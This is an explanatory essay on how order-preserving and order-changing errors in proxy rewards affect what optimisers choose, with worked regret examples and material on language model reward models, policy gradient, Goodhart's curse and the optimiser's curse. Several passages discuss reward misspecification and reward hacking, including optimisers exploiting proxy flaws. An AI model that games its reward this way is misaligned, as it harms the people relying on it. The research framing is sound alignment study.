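# Ordinal and cardinal errors in reward: which ones change what an optimiser does

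## Rankings, magnitudes and what it means to distort a reward

A reward function gives a number to each result that a decision-maker can bring about. An optimiser is a procedure that uses those numbers to choose, such as a route planner, a points system for job applicants, or the training process that shapes a language model. People can rarely write down exactly what they value, so they give the optimiser a stand-in, which usually differs from their real values somewhere. It can score a worse result above a better one. It can also rank the results correctly but misstate how much better one is than another. Decision theorists call information about order *ordinal* and information about the size of differences *cardinal*. Some optimisers respond only to order and others to both, so the same faulty reward can be harmless in one system and harmful in another.

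Many current examples come from language models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, receives a score and shifts towards answers that score well. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that even the scores developers call "verifiable" are imperfect. Scores for code come from unit tests, which check only some of the ways a program can fail. Automatic checkers for mathematics usually ignore the intermediate steps and sometimes misread the answer. When quality is a matter of human taste, the score comes from a reward model, a network trained on examples to predict which of two answers people prefer.

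### The terms, by way of a drive to work

An *outcome* is the complete result of a choice. For example, if a driver reaches the office at 8.50, having paid a toll and in a bad mood, the time, the toll and the mood are all part of one outcome. *True utility*, written u, is the function that assigns each outcome its value to whoever set the task. The driver cares about all three, and u combines them into a single number. The *proxy reward*, written r, is the function that the optimiser receives. For a route planner, r might depend only on the predicted travel time, with shorter times scoring higher.

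An *exact maximiser* always takes the option with the highest value (written mathematically as argmax). One example is a planner that always proposes the route with the shortest predicted time, whether that route is faster than the next best by ten seconds or by an hour.

A route's travel time varies from day to day, so we can treat each route as a *lottery*, a set of outcomes with a probability for each. Suppose the motorway takes 30 minutes on nine days in ten and 90 minutes on the tenth. The *expected value* of its travel time is the average weighted by the probabilities, 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 90 = 36 minutes. Similarly, a lottery that yields outcome x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂ and so on has expected utility p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … .

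A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. "Motorway, unless the radio reports an accident" is a policy in which every probability is 0 or 1. A driver who tosses a coin to choose between two roads on clear days also follows a policy, as does a language model, which gives each possible reply to a prompt some probability. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues define a policy's value as the expected sum of its rewards over time, possibly with later rewards counting for less, and rank policies by that value. A reward function therefore ranks policies as well as single outcomes.

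*Regret* is the true utility lost by following the proxy instead of true utility. If the driver would value the best available route at 8, and the planner's choice turns out to be worth 5, the regret is 3. For an exact maximiser with known outcomes the formula is

regret = u(best outcome by u) − u(best outcome by r).

When outcomes depend on chance, the two terms are expected utilities. Regret measures how much worse the choice is, so errors in the numbers matter only if they affect what is chosen. A planner that gets every travel time badly wrong but still sends the driver down the best road has zero regret.

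### Order, size and the rescalings that keep them

The finishing positions in a race are ordinal information and the finishing times are cardinal. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) show how much the difference can matter with an imagined comparison of two language models on three prompts. Model A avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100. Model B does slightly better on the other two, with gains worth 0.2 each. Counting only wins puts B ahead by two to one, because a life-saving correction and a spelling fix each count as one win. If the sizes of the gains are added up instead, A leads by 100 to 0.4.

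Mathematically, each kind of information corresponds to a family of rescalings that leave it intact. An *increasing transformation* h gives a higher number to whatever had a higher number before:

if u(x) > u(y), then h(u(x)) > h(u(y)).

Taking the square root of every utility does this, as does cubing it. Ordinal information survives any such treatment, and nothing else is guaranteed to. A *positive affine transformation* is much more restricted. It multiplies by a positive constant and adds another constant:

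r(x) = a·u(x) + b, with a > 0.

Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit (multiply by 1.8, add 32) changes the temperatures but preserves the ratios between gaps. If the warming from Monday to Tuesday was three times the warming from Tuesday to Wednesday on one scale, it was three times on the other. Cardinal information here means these ratios. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates it with a traveller who puts Amsterdam at 0, Bangkok at 0.75 and Cardiff at 1. Scores of 1, 4 and 5 carry the same information, since each is four times the old score plus one, and Bangkok is still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Calling Cardiff "five times as good" as Amsterdam is meaningless on either set of scores, because the zero point is arbitrary.

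The terms "ordinal" and "cardinal" come from economics. Vilfredo Pareto usually gets the credit for showing, in the 1900s, that the theory of consumer demand needs only an order of preference among baskets of goods, and Slutsky, Hicks and Allen completed this work by 1939, as Baccelli and Mongin recount in *Choice-based cardinal utility* (2016). Moscati (2013) argues that cardinal utility in today's sense, fixed up to a positive affine transformation, entered economics between 1909 and 1944, during the shift to ordinal utility rather than before it. Oskar Lange revived the comparison of utility differences in 1934, and in the 1940s von Neumann and Morgenstern tied cardinal utility to preferences among lotteries.

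### Two kinds of distortion

An *order-preserving distortion* is a proxy that ranks all outcomes as true utility does but gets the sizes of the gaps wrong. It is a purely cardinal error. In symbols r = h(u), where h is increasing but not affine. A teacher who marks on a curve that bunches the best pupils together introduces a distortion of this sort: nobody overtakes anybody, though the top of the class looks closer than it is. (A positive affine transformation of u does not count, since it keeps the relative gaps. For most optimisers it is a mere change of units, though softmax optimisers turn out to be sensitive even to the unit.)

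An *order-changing distortion* is an ordinal error in which the proxy r reverses the order of at least two outcomes, so that u(x) > u(y) but r(x) < r(y). Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built one into a traffic simulation by rewarding high average speed instead of short average journey times. Stopping a car on the slip road keeps the motorway flowing, which raises average speed, but it also delays the passengers in the stopped car, which raises average journey time. The proxy therefore scores the blocked slip road above the open one, although its true utility is lower.

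In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) test whether a proxy preserves the true order of answers. They multiply the difference in proxy reward between two answers by the difference in true reward, and require the product to be positive for every pair. A tie makes the product zero, so it fails the test without reversing the order. For example, if a correct program and a subtly broken one pass the same unit tests, the proxy doesn't distinguish between them, and an optimiser may produce either.

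Ranking accuracy, which Shang and colleagues describe as the main measure of reward models, is the share of test comparisons in which the proxy scores the preferred answer highest. It cannot detect a distortion that preserves the order of the answers. Mean squared error, the average squared difference between proxy and true reward, does detect such a distortion, but it also counts a harmless constant added to every score as an error.

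Real errors are usually a mixture of ordinal and cardinal. Pan and colleagues classify them by source instead. In a misweighting, the proxy includes the right considerations but gives them the wrong weights. In an ontological error, it uses a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as speed instead of journey time. In a scope error, it measures too small an area, such as the motorways alone when congestion has moved to the side streets. None of these types corresponds to "ordinal" or "cardinal", and a small calculation shows why. Suppose the true penalty for a journey is its length in minutes plus 2 for each hard braking, and a proxy adds only 0.5 for each braking.

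| Route | Minutes | Hard brakings | True cost | Proxy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 1 | 32 | 30.5 |
| B | 28 | 3 | 34 | 29.5 |
| C | 40 | 1 | 42 | 40.5 |

One wrong weight leaves the gap between A and C correct, widens the gap between B and C from 8 to 11, and ranks B above A when B should be below. Pan and colleagues built nine faulty proxies across four simulated tasks, and five of them led to policies with low true reward: one of the four misweightings, three of the four ontological errors and the single scope error. Nine cases are far too few to show which type is worst, but they do show that a wrong reward need not produce bad behaviour.

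Reward models learned from human comparisons mix the two kinds of error for another reason. Sun and colleagues assume that annotators misorder a pair more often when the true gap is small. In their worked example, where the quality of replies to a prompt follows a bell curve, annotators label about 67% of pairs correctly at one setting and about 84% when they are more discerning or the replies more varied. If the assumption holds, reversals cluster among near-ties, where a single reversal does little harm. The assumption is convenient but probably not safe. Whitfill and Slocum observe that nearly everyone will prefer a reply without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone will prefer accurate medical advice to dangerous advice, so how easily people can tell two replies apart is a poor guide to how much the difference matters. A medical error that looks plausible is more worrying,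 because it is hard to spot and matters a great deal.

Purely cardinal errors, then, arise mostly in artificial settings. They are still worth studying separately because optimisers respond differently to ordinal and cardinal errors, and when a real proxy contains both, it is impossible to tell whether the reversed rankings or the wrong gaps caused the harm.

### Three outcomes and two distorted rewards

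The examples from here on use three outcomes, called Poor, Fair and Good. They could be three grades of translation, or three ways a journey might turn out.

| Outcome | True utility u | Convex proxy u²/10 | Concave proxy √(10u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair | 6 | 3.6 | 7.75 |
| Good | 10 | 10 | 10 |

All three columns rank the outcomes in the same order, so both proxies are order-preserving distortions with perfect ranking accuracy. The formulas leave Poor at 0 and Good at 10, so only the score for Fair is wrong. The convex proxy, whose curve gets steeper as utility rises, lowers Fair's score towards Poor's. The concave proxy, whose curve flattens as utility rises, raises it towards Good's. (The 7.75 is rounded.)

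### The claim, and what decides it

A popular claim is that a perfect maximiser needs only the right ranking, whatever the sizes of the gaps. Sun and colleagues make a version of this claim for language models. They argue that because the aim is to find the best response, a reward model need only match the true reward up to an increasing transformation, and they name sampling-based optimisation (generating several replies and keeping the one that scores highest) as a setting where that is enough. Whitfill and Slocum prove, in apparent contradiction, that no training algorithm that sees only ordinal comparisons of replies can always select the most preferred model from those available. Both results can hold because they apply to different problems, which we can distinguish by asking three questions.

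A claim that a reward's ranking is correct has to specify what is being ranked. Keeping the highest-scoring reply to one prompt requires a ranking of replies to that prompt. Choosing between two models requires a ranking of whole models, each of which replies to many prompts. When no available model is best on every prompt, a gain on one prompt has to be weighed against a loss on another, and a correct order within each prompt doesn't determine how to weigh them. Similarly, a correct ranking of single steps can fail to determine the ranking of complete plans.

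Certainty also affects whether the size of rewards matters. If every road takes a known time, the planner can compare outcomes directly. If the motorway is usually fast but occasionally slow, the planner has to calculate an expected value, which depends on the reward numbers themselves as well as their order.

The claim concerns exact maximisers, but many real systems turn values into choices differently. A softmax optimiser gives every option some chance of being chosen. In the simplest case, the probabilities are proportional to exp(β × reward), where β sets how strongly the optimiser favours high rewards. A rank-based optimiser's choices, random or not, depend only on the order of the rewards it compares, as in a talent contest where the top two contestants advance whatever their margins.

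The learning procedure can matter as much as the reward. Shang and colleagues studied policy gradient, the standard way of training language models by reinforcement learning, which shifts probability towards answers that score above the current average. The shift is larger for answers the model already gives often, so a mediocre but common answer can gain probability and stall progress for an arbitrarily long time. A proxy that wrongly scores the mediocre answer low can therefore raise true reward faster than training on the true reward. The proof covers a simplified case, with a single prompt and exact gradients. In experiments on language models, accuracy measures that account for the harm done by each misranking usually tracked performance after training better than plain ranking accuracy did, although the correlation was sometimes still weak. A policy-gradient learner stopped partway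 through training can therefore have negative regret, which is impossible for an exact maximiser choosing among known outcomes.

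## Choosing among certain outcomes: checking that the ranking is enough

The popular claim that the right ranking is enough holds for an exact maximiser that knows where every option leads, so this is the easiest optimiser to check.

The proof is short. Let r = f(u), where f is strictly increasing.

1. Suppose x is a truly best option, so that u(x) ≥ u(y) for every available y. Then f(u(x)) ≥ f(u(y)) for every y, and x also has the highest proxy reward.
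2. Suppose instead that x has the highest proxy reward but some available y is truly better, so that u(y) > u(x). Then f(u(y)) > f(u(x)), which contradicts the assumption that x has the highest proxy reward. So no available option is better than x.

The options ranked first under the proxy are therefore exactly those ranked first under true utility, so regret is zero. With Poor, Fair and Good available, the optimiser takes Good under u, the convex proxy and the concave proxy. It would still take Good if the proxy scored Fair at 0.001 or at 9.999. The function f does not have to be smooth either. A rule that added a million points to every outcome worth more than 5 would leave the ranking unchanged.

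The proof also covers infinitely many options, provided a best one exists. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth imagines a world with two valuable features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). True utility is x + y, and limited resources impose the constraint 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best state that meets this constraint has x = y ≈ 3.32. Applying the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), converts every total to a value between 0 and 1. The differences between good states almost vanish, but the best state remains the same.

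### One set of options or every set

When an optimiser makes a single choice from a fixed set, a correct ranking is more than enough, because only the best option has to be in the right place. Suppose a proxy scores Poor at 5, Fair at 2 and Good at 10. It ranks Poor above Fair, which is an ordinal error, but the optimiser still takes Good and loses nothing.

If Good then becomes unavailable, the same proxy leads the optimiser to take Poor, worth 0, when it could have had Fair, worth 6. A proxy that has to work for every possible set of options needs the whole ranking right, because any two outcomes could turn out to be the only ones on offer. If x is truly better than y and the choice is between those two, the optimiser chooses correctly only if r(x) > r(y). A proxy that gets every such pair right also gets every larger set right, by the second step of the proof. (Outcomes of equal true utility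 are an exception. The proxy can put them in either order at no cost.)

Many real cases fall between these extremes. A recruiter with 200 applicants who expects at most two refusals needs a ranking that puts the best three first, in the right order. The order of the other 197 doesn't matter. In general, if at most k options can drop out, the proxy must rank the top k + 1 options correctly.

An evaluator who already knows the true order, which is usually the hard part, can check a full ranking by comparing only neighbouring outcomes. Rewards are numbers, so if each outcome scores higher than the next one down, it also scores higher than everything below that. A thousand outcomes therefore need 999 comparisons, out of 499,500 possible pairs.

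### Ties, tolerances and new options

The proof assumes that f is strictly increasing, that the optimiser finds the exact maximum, and that the ranking covers every available option. Real systems often fail to meet one of these conditions.

Engineers often clip rewards, capping them so that a few huge values don't dominate training, but this can create ties between outcomes of different true utility. If the cap is 6, Poor still scores 0, but Fair and Good both score 6. The first step of the proof still holds, so Good still has the highest score, but the second step fails, and Fair ties with it. An optimiser that breaks ties by tossing a coin has an expected regret of 2. If the proxy also includes a tiny penalty for effort, and Good takes slightly more effort than Fair, the optimiser always chooses Fair and the regret is 4. A cap of 8 would do no harm, because only Good reaches it. Clipping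 can cause a wrong choice only when two or more available outcomes of different true utility reach the cap.

A reward can also saturate, flattening out without becoming completely flat. The sigmoid is strictly increasing, so mathematically it never creates a tie, but computers store numbers with limited precision. If we measured the three outcomes in units a fifth of the size, they would be worth 0, 30 and 50. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the sigmoids of 30 and 50 both round to exactly 1, so the optimiser could no longer distinguish Fair from Good.

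The second condition fails when a search stops early. Suppose the search accepts any option whose proxy reward is within a tolerance ε of the best. It is then guaranteed to choose the best option only if the gap in proxy reward between that option and the next is larger than ε, so the sizes of the gaps matter.

| Gap | True utility u | Convex proxy | Concave proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good over Fair | 4 | 6.4 | 2.25 |
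| Fair over Poor | 6 | 3.6 | 7.75 |

With all three outcomes available and ε = 3, a search on true utility must return Good. A search on the concave proxy may return Fair, at a regret of 4. A search on the convex proxy must still return Good, because that proxy widens the gap between Good and Fair. If Good is unavailable and ε = 4, a search on the convex proxy may return Poor, while a search on the concave proxy must return Fair. A distortion can mislead this kind of search when it shrinks the gap between the best available options. Even a change of units can do this. If every utility is divided by ten, the gap between Good and Fair shrinks to 0.4, and a search with ε still at 3 may return any of the three outcomes.

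If the distortion f has slope s near the top, a search that stops within a tolerance ε of the highest proxy reward can lose about ε/s in true utility. The loss can be much larger if the curve levels off completely. For example, with utilities between 0 and 1, the slope of the proxy 1 − (1 − u)² falls to zero at u = 1. A search that stops within 0.0001 of the highest proxy reward can then be 0.01 short in true utility, a hundred times the tolerance. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) arrives at a similar condition for softmax optimisers, with rewards that express a reply's rank on a scale from 0 to 1. Under strong enough optimisation, all smooth increasing rescalings of those ranks lead to the same policy, as long as their slope at the top is not zero.

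For trained systems, some tolerance is probably unavoidable. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that three kinds of error keep a trained model from meeting its objective exactly: the model may be unable to represent the ideal behaviour (approximation error), the training data are finite (estimation error), and the training procedure may not find the best settings (optimisation error). Optimisation error is the closest to a search that stops early. Unlike ε, none of these errors has a known limit, so an evaluator can't simply compare them with the gap at the top.

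New options break the third condition. Suppose someone checks the convex proxy on Poor, Fair and Good and finds the order correct, but then a fourth outcome becomes available that is truly worth −5 and scores 12. The optimiser chooses it, and the regret is 15. Undervaluing a new outcome can also cause regret. If the new outcome is truly worth 14 but scores only 9, the optimiser stays with Good, and the regret is 4. An increasing relationship between proxy and true utility would prevent both errors if it held for every possible outcome, but a test can only confirm it for the outcomes tested.

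People often discover the new options because of the proxy. In Neth's example, a university department counts publications as a stand-in for research success. At first, more papers do mean more success. Then the staff start sending journals variations of the same paper, an option that nobody had in mind when choosing the measure. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article from Arbital, an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment, explains why a wider search makes this worse. Even without looking for errors, an optimiser tends to find them, because it looks for very high proxy rewards and these are unusually likely to occur where the proxy overstates true value. If each new option has a one in 10,000 chance of being bad but outscoring Good, adding 100 options carries a risk of about 1%, and adding 10,000 carries a risk of 63%.

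### One outcome in a million

Errors that change the order of outcomes can do harm even when the reward isn't clipped and the search is exact. Suppose there are a million outcomes, with true values of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 1,000,000, and a proxy ranks them correctly except that it puts the worst one first. An exact maximiser of the proxy picks that outcome, and the regret is 999,999, the largest possible.

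By the usual measure of agreement the proxy is nearly perfect. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. For n outcomes, where d is the difference between an outcome's two positions, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

The misplaced outcome moves by n − 1 places and each of the other n − 1 outcomes moves by one, so Σd² = (n − 1)² + (n − 1) = n(n − 1). The correlation is therefore 1 − 6/(n + 1), or about 0.999994. A proxy that puts the best outcome first and ranks all the others in reverse has a correlation of about −0.999994, yet the exact maximiser still chooses the best outcome, so its regret is zero.

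Random testing would probably miss the misplaced outcome. Only two pairs in a million are in the wrong order, so an evaluator who checks 1,000 random pairs has about a 0.2% chance of finding a misordered one. Checking whether the proxy's top-ranked outcome is actually good is far better. The size of the loss still depends on the true gaps in value between outcomes. If all million outcomes were worth between 9.9 and 10, the loss from the same reversal would be at most 0.1.

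Errors about which outcome ranks first can be systematic. Suppose the proxy in Neth's world of happiness and beauty measures only happiness. The optimiser puts all its resources into happiness and ends up with x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a total of 4.25 when 6.64 was possible. The same happens whenever valuable features compete for limited resources and the proxy omits some of them. As long as an omitted feature is above its minimum, the optimiser can raise the proxy reward by cutting that feature and moving the freed resources to a measured one. The state the proxy ranks first therefore has every omitted feature at its minimum, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved in 2020.

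Judging whether neglect is a mistake takes little information about true utility. If every truly best state has some omitted feature above its minimum, optimising the proxy must miss the best state. This condition depends only on which states are best, so it holds under any rescaling of u that keeps those states best. Neth uses a stronger condition to show that optimisation leaves things worse than they were at the start. The starting state must have some omitted feature above its minimum and be better than every feasible state in which that feature is at its minimum. Checking this requires knowing which states are better than others, but not by how much. An optimiser that ends at a state worth 4.25 makes things worse if it starts from x = y = 3, worth 6, and slightly better if it starts from x = y = 2, worth 4, although its regret is 2.4 in both cases.

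Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell used a different condition, which isn't met if true utility has a lower limit. Passing the true utility x + y through a sigmoid gives it a lower limit, but changes neither the best state nor the state that the proxy leads to. Neth reasonably takes this as a sign that their condition misses the real cause of the failure.

### An AI that only compares

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* argued that if only the order of options matters, an AI might not need a scale of value. The post claims that most plans for giving AI human values will fail under strong optimisation, partly because of the *optimiser's curse*. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave that name to a bias in decisions based on imperfect estimates. The option with the highest estimate tends to be overestimated, so the chooser is disappointed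 on average. In the paper's simplest example, which the forum article *Optimizer's Curse* quotes, three options are all worth 0 and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85, even though the three options are equally good.

The commenter asks why disappointment matters if the choice is right. One AI might estimate how good each option is, while a "comparative" AI can tell which of two options is better but not whether both are wonderful or both are awful. The comparative AI has no expectation of how good its choice will be, so it can't be disappointed. The two would still buy the same shares and give the same advice, and the commenter would have no strong preference between them. Giving either one the wrong goal would be equally dangerous.

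The argument is right about errors of scale and level. If an AI overestimates every outcome by 50, or doubles every estimate, it still makes the same choice. The commenter mentions only positive affine transformations, but when outcomes are certain, the proof holds for every strictly increasing transformation.

The argument assumes, first, that the comparisons form a ranking. Numbers always do, but separate comparisons can form a cycle, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Then no option is best, and the AI's choice depends on the order in which it compares them.

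It also assumes that errors don't favour some kinds of option over others. The commenter says that taking the top-ranked option is always best in expectation, but this can fail when some estimates are much less reliable than others. A comment in another forum discussion, *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions*, identifies this condition and gives an example from charity, where the value of AI safety research is far more uncertain than the short-term benefit of giving people cash. Suppose one option is known to be worth 1, and three others are truly worth 0 but have estimates with a standard deviation of 2. There is a 67% chance that at least one of the three scores above 1 and is chosen instead. A comparative AI that relies on the same evidence makes the same mistake, unless its comparisons allow for reliability. Another commenter on the LessWrong post points out that the choice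 is safe when the gap at the top is large enough. If every estimate is off by less than half the true gap between the best option and the next, the best option still comes first. Between Good and Fair, this means errors must be below 2, or below about 1.1 if they enter after the concave proxy has compressed the gap.

The post's author conceded that an AI with no scale can't technically suffer from the curse, but suspected that something like it remains, and knew of no proof. A weak version is easy to prove. If the AI's top choice doesn't truly rank first, it must rank lower, so the AI has overrated it.

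The shop example assumes that each option leads to a known outcome. A proof by Whitfill and Slocum implies that, to rank every gamble correctly by expected utility, a comparative AI would need the sizes of the gaps in utility between outcomes in some form.

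## Choosing among gambles: checking the size of the gaps

Suppose a translation agency has two programs. The old one always produces a Fair translation. The new one produces a Good translation with probability p and a Poor one otherwise. The agency can't choose between them just by knowing that Good beats Fair and Fair beats Poor, because it also has to weigh the chance of a better result against the chance of a worse one. The old program has a true utility of 6 and the new one has an expected true utility of 10p, so the new one is better when p is above 0.6. The convex proxy scores Fair at 3.6, so an exact maximiser of that proxy switches to the new program once p passes 0.36. Both scales rank the outcomes in the same order, but they lead to different choices when p is between 0.36 and 0.6.

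### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that averaging utilities by their probabilities, which can look like an arbitrary way to handle risk, follows from four conditions, or axioms, on a person's preferences among lotteries. Let L, M and N be any lotteries, and let pL + (1 − p)N be the lottery that leads to L with probability p and to N otherwise.

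1. *Completeness*: the person prefers L to M, prefers M to L, or is indifferent between them.
2. *Transitivity*: if L is at least as good as M, and M is at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
3. *Continuity*: if L is better than M and M is better than N, some probability p makes pL + (1 − p)N exactly as good as M.
4. *Independence*: L is at least as good as M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N is at least as good as pM + (1 − p)N, for every N and every p above 0.

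By the theorem, a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the person prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. This function is unique up to a positive affine transformation.

With three outcomes, the proof is short. We set Poor's utility to 0 and Good's to 1. By continuity, there is a probability v at which the person is indifferent between Fair for certain and a gamble that gives Good with probability v and Poor otherwise. We set Fair's utility to v. Any lottery gives Fair with some probability b and Good with some probability c. By independence, replacing Fair with the equivalent gamble makes the lottery neither better nor worse for the person. The lottery then gives Good with probability c + bv and Poor otherwise. Independence also implies that a higher chance of Good is better, so the person ranks lotteries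 by c + bv, which is their expected utility.

Suppose another function w also gives the right ranking when we average it. It must make Fair equal in value to the equivalent gamble:

w(Fair) = v·w(Good) + (1 − v)·w(Poor) = w(Poor) + v·[w(Good) − w(Poor)].

So w is u multiplied by the positive constant w(Good) − w(Poor), plus the constant w(Poor). We can freely choose two of the scores, such as those for Poor and Good, but the person's preferences then determine the third.

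### Reading a gap as a probability

The theorem gives a practical meaning to the size of a gap. On a scale with Poor at 0 and Good at 1, Fair's utility is its *indifference probability*, the chance of Good at which a gamble between Good and Poor is exactly as good as Fair. A cardinal error about Fair is therefore an error in this probability, which is 6/10 = 0.6 for the true utility, 0.36 for the convex proxy and about 0.775 for the concave proxy.

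An evaluator can therefore tell which choices a distortion will change. The optimiser chooses wrongly when p lies between the true indifference probability and the proxy's, and correctly otherwise.

| Chance of Good (p) | True value of gamble | Best choice | Choice under convex proxy | Choice under concave proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3.0 | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| 0.40 | 4.0 | Fair | Gamble (regret 2.0) | Fair |
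| 0.55 | 5.5 | Fair | Gamble (regret 0.5) | Fair |
| 0.65 | 6.5 | Gamble | Gamble | Fair (regret 0.5) |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | Gamble | Gamble | Fair (regret 1.5) |
| 0.80 | 8.0 | Gamble | Gamble | Gamble |

Under the convex proxy, the regret is 6 − 10p when p lies between 0.36 and 0.6, so it can approach 2.4. Under the concave proxy, it is 10p − 6 when p lies between 0.6 and 0.775, so it can approach 1.75. In both cases the regret falls linearly to zero as p approaches 0.6. If every value of p is equally likely, an error of size d in the indifference probability produces an average regret of 5d², so halving the error cuts the average regret to a quarter. The average regret is about 0.29 for the convex proxy and 0.15 for the concave one.

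The same check works when neither option is certain. Suppose program A gives Good 50% of the time, Fair 10% and Poor 40%, while program B gives Good 20% of the time, Fair 70% and Poor 10%. Choosing A over B raises the chance of Good by 0.3 and lowers the chance of Fair by 0.6. A is better only if 0.3 is more than 0.6 times Fair's indifference probability, so that probability must be below 0.5. True utility and the concave proxy favour B, but the convex proxy favours A, which results in a regret of 0.6.

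With more outcomes there are more numbers to check, since every outcome between the worst and the best has its own indifference probability. There is a simple limit on the total damage, however. Let e(x) = r(x) − u(x) be the proxy's error on outcome x, and suppose the optimiser chooses L when M is truly best. L has at least as high an expected proxy reward as M, so its shortfall in true utility must come from the errors:

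regret ≤ (expected error of L) − (expected error of M) ≤ largest error − smallest error.

The convex proxy's errors on Poor, Fair and Good are 0, −2.4 and 0, so no set of gambles over these outcomes can cause a regret above 2.4. An error that is the same for every outcome adds nothing to the regret, consistent with the theorem.

### Too much risk and too little

The convex proxy made the agency gamble too readily, and the concave proxy made it too cautious. The same pattern holds for any convex or concave distortion when one of two options is certain. By *Jensen's inequality*, the average of h(u) is at least h of the average of u for any convex function h. So if a gamble's expected true utility is at least as high as that of a certain outcome, its expected proxy reward is also at least as high as that outcome's. A convex distortion therefore never makes an optimiser refuse a gamble that is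 better than the certain outcome, but it can make the optimiser accept one that is worse. A concave distortion reverses the inequality, so it can make an optimiser refuse a better gamble but never accept a worse one.

"Convex" here means convex as a function of true utility, so a reward that looks neutral can still encourage too much risk. Suppose a person values money by its square root, so that £0, £36 and £100 are worth 0, 6 and 10 to them, the same utilities as Poor, Fair and Good. A reward that counts pounds gives 0, 36 and 100, which is the convex proxy multiplied by ten. An optimiser that maximises expected pounds will take gambles this person would refuse.

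An example from evolutionary biology shows how much the curve matters. Heller and Nehama (2023), in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*, consider a choice between 2 offspring for certain and a gamble that gives 1 or 5 with equal probability. If utility is the number of offspring, the gamble is as good as a certain 3, its ordinary average. With logarithmic utility, it is as good as the geometric mean, about 2.24. With a more sharply curved utility, −1 divided by the number of offspring, it is as good as the harmonic mean, about 1.67. All three functions increase with the number of offspring, but the gamble is better than the certain 2 under the first two and worse under the third.

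The direction of the mistake is harder to predict when both options are risky and the distortion treats them differently. In *Comparative Statics for the Subjective*, Whitmeyer (2025) considers changes in monetary payoffs that do not reverse the order of two options in any state of the world, or the order of the states for either option. Whitmeyer proves that such a change pushes every risk-averse expected-utility maximiser towards the safer option, whatever their beliefs and exact utility function, if and only if three conditions hold. The riskier option must not improve in bad states, the safer option must not get worse in good states, and the safer option's expected payoff must not fall relative to the riskier option's, under the beliefs that originally made a risk-neutral person indifferent.

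Suppose plan A pays 4 in a bad year and 6 in a good one, while plan B pays 0 and 10. A faulty forecast exaggerates the swings in both, reporting 3 and 7 for A and −2 and 11 for B. These figures meet all three conditions, so the error can move a risk-averse person towards A but not towards B. Even a risk-neutral person, who should choose B when the chance of a good year is above 50%, will choose it only when the chance is above about 56%.

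### Understating a rare disaster

The regrets so far have been small because the outcomes were close in value. Suppose the new translation program produces Good translations except that, with probability q, it gets the dose wrong in a medical leaflet and a patient dies. This outcome, Disaster, has a true utility of −10,000, but the proxy scores it at −100. The proxy scores everything else correctly, and it still ranks every outcome correctly because Disaster remains below Poor.

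The new program's true expected utility is 10(1 − q) − 10,000q = 10 − 10,010q. This is higher than the old program's 6 only if q is below about 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500. Its expected value under the proxy is 10 − 110q, so the optimiser accepts any q below about 0.036, or 1 in 27. If q is 1%, the new program's proxy value is 8.9 and the optimiser chooses it. Its true expected utility is −90.1, so the regret is 96.1. If q is just below the proxy's threshold, the regret is about 360.

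On a scale with Disaster at 0 and Good at 1, the distortion moves Fair's indifference probability only from 0.9996 to 0.9636. The largest possible regret in a choice of this kind is the error in probability multiplied by the true gap between the worst and best outcomes. Here that is 0.036 × 10,010, or about 360, so a small error in probability can cause a large regret. An evaluator who rescales every reward to run from 0 to 1 and then looks for large errors would probably overlook this one.

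Testing the new program on real documents might not reveal the problem either. If the risk of a disaster is 1% per document, there is a 37% chance that a test on 100 documents will produce none. In that case the new program will have done better than the old one on every document.

Overstating the disaster does much less harm in this example. If the proxy scored it at −1,000,000, the optimiser would reject the new program whenever the risk was above about 1 in 250,000. This would sometimes be a mistake, but the regret would always be less than 4, the difference between Good and Fair. This supports using large penalties when the cautious option is acceptable. If the cautious option were dangerous, as when a doctor withholds a risky treatment from a dying patient, an exaggerated penalty could be just as harmful as an understated one.

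### When the ranking is still enough

Some gambles are better than others however we measure the gaps. Lottery L *first-order stochastically dominates* lottery M if, for every level of utility, L is at least as likely as M to reach that level, and for some level it is more likely to. The idea has been standard in decision theory since the 1960s, and *Max- and min-stability under first-order stochastic dominance* (2024) cites Quirk and Saposnik (1962) and Hadar and Russell (1969) among the early sources for it.

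For two lotteries that differ in their chances of reaching some level, L has the higher expected reward under every strictly increasing transformation of utility exactly when L dominates M. To prove this, list the possible utility levels from lowest to highest as u₁, u₂, …, uₙ. A lottery always reaches the lowest level, and it adds the next gap each time it reaches a higher one. Under a transformation h, its expected reward is therefore

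h(u₁) + [h(u₂) − h(u₁)] × P(at least u₂) + … + [h(uₙ) − h(uₙ₋₁)] × P(at least uₙ).

When we subtract M's expected reward from L's, the first term cancels. Each remaining term is a gap multiplied by L's chance of reaching that level minus M's. The gaps are all positive because h is increasing.

1. If L dominates M, none of these differences is negative and at least one is positive. L therefore has the higher expected reward, whatever the sizes of the gaps.
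2. If L doesn't dominate M, then M has a better chance of reaching some level. Choose a transformation that makes the gap just below that level enormous and all the other gaps tiny. M then has the higher expected reward.

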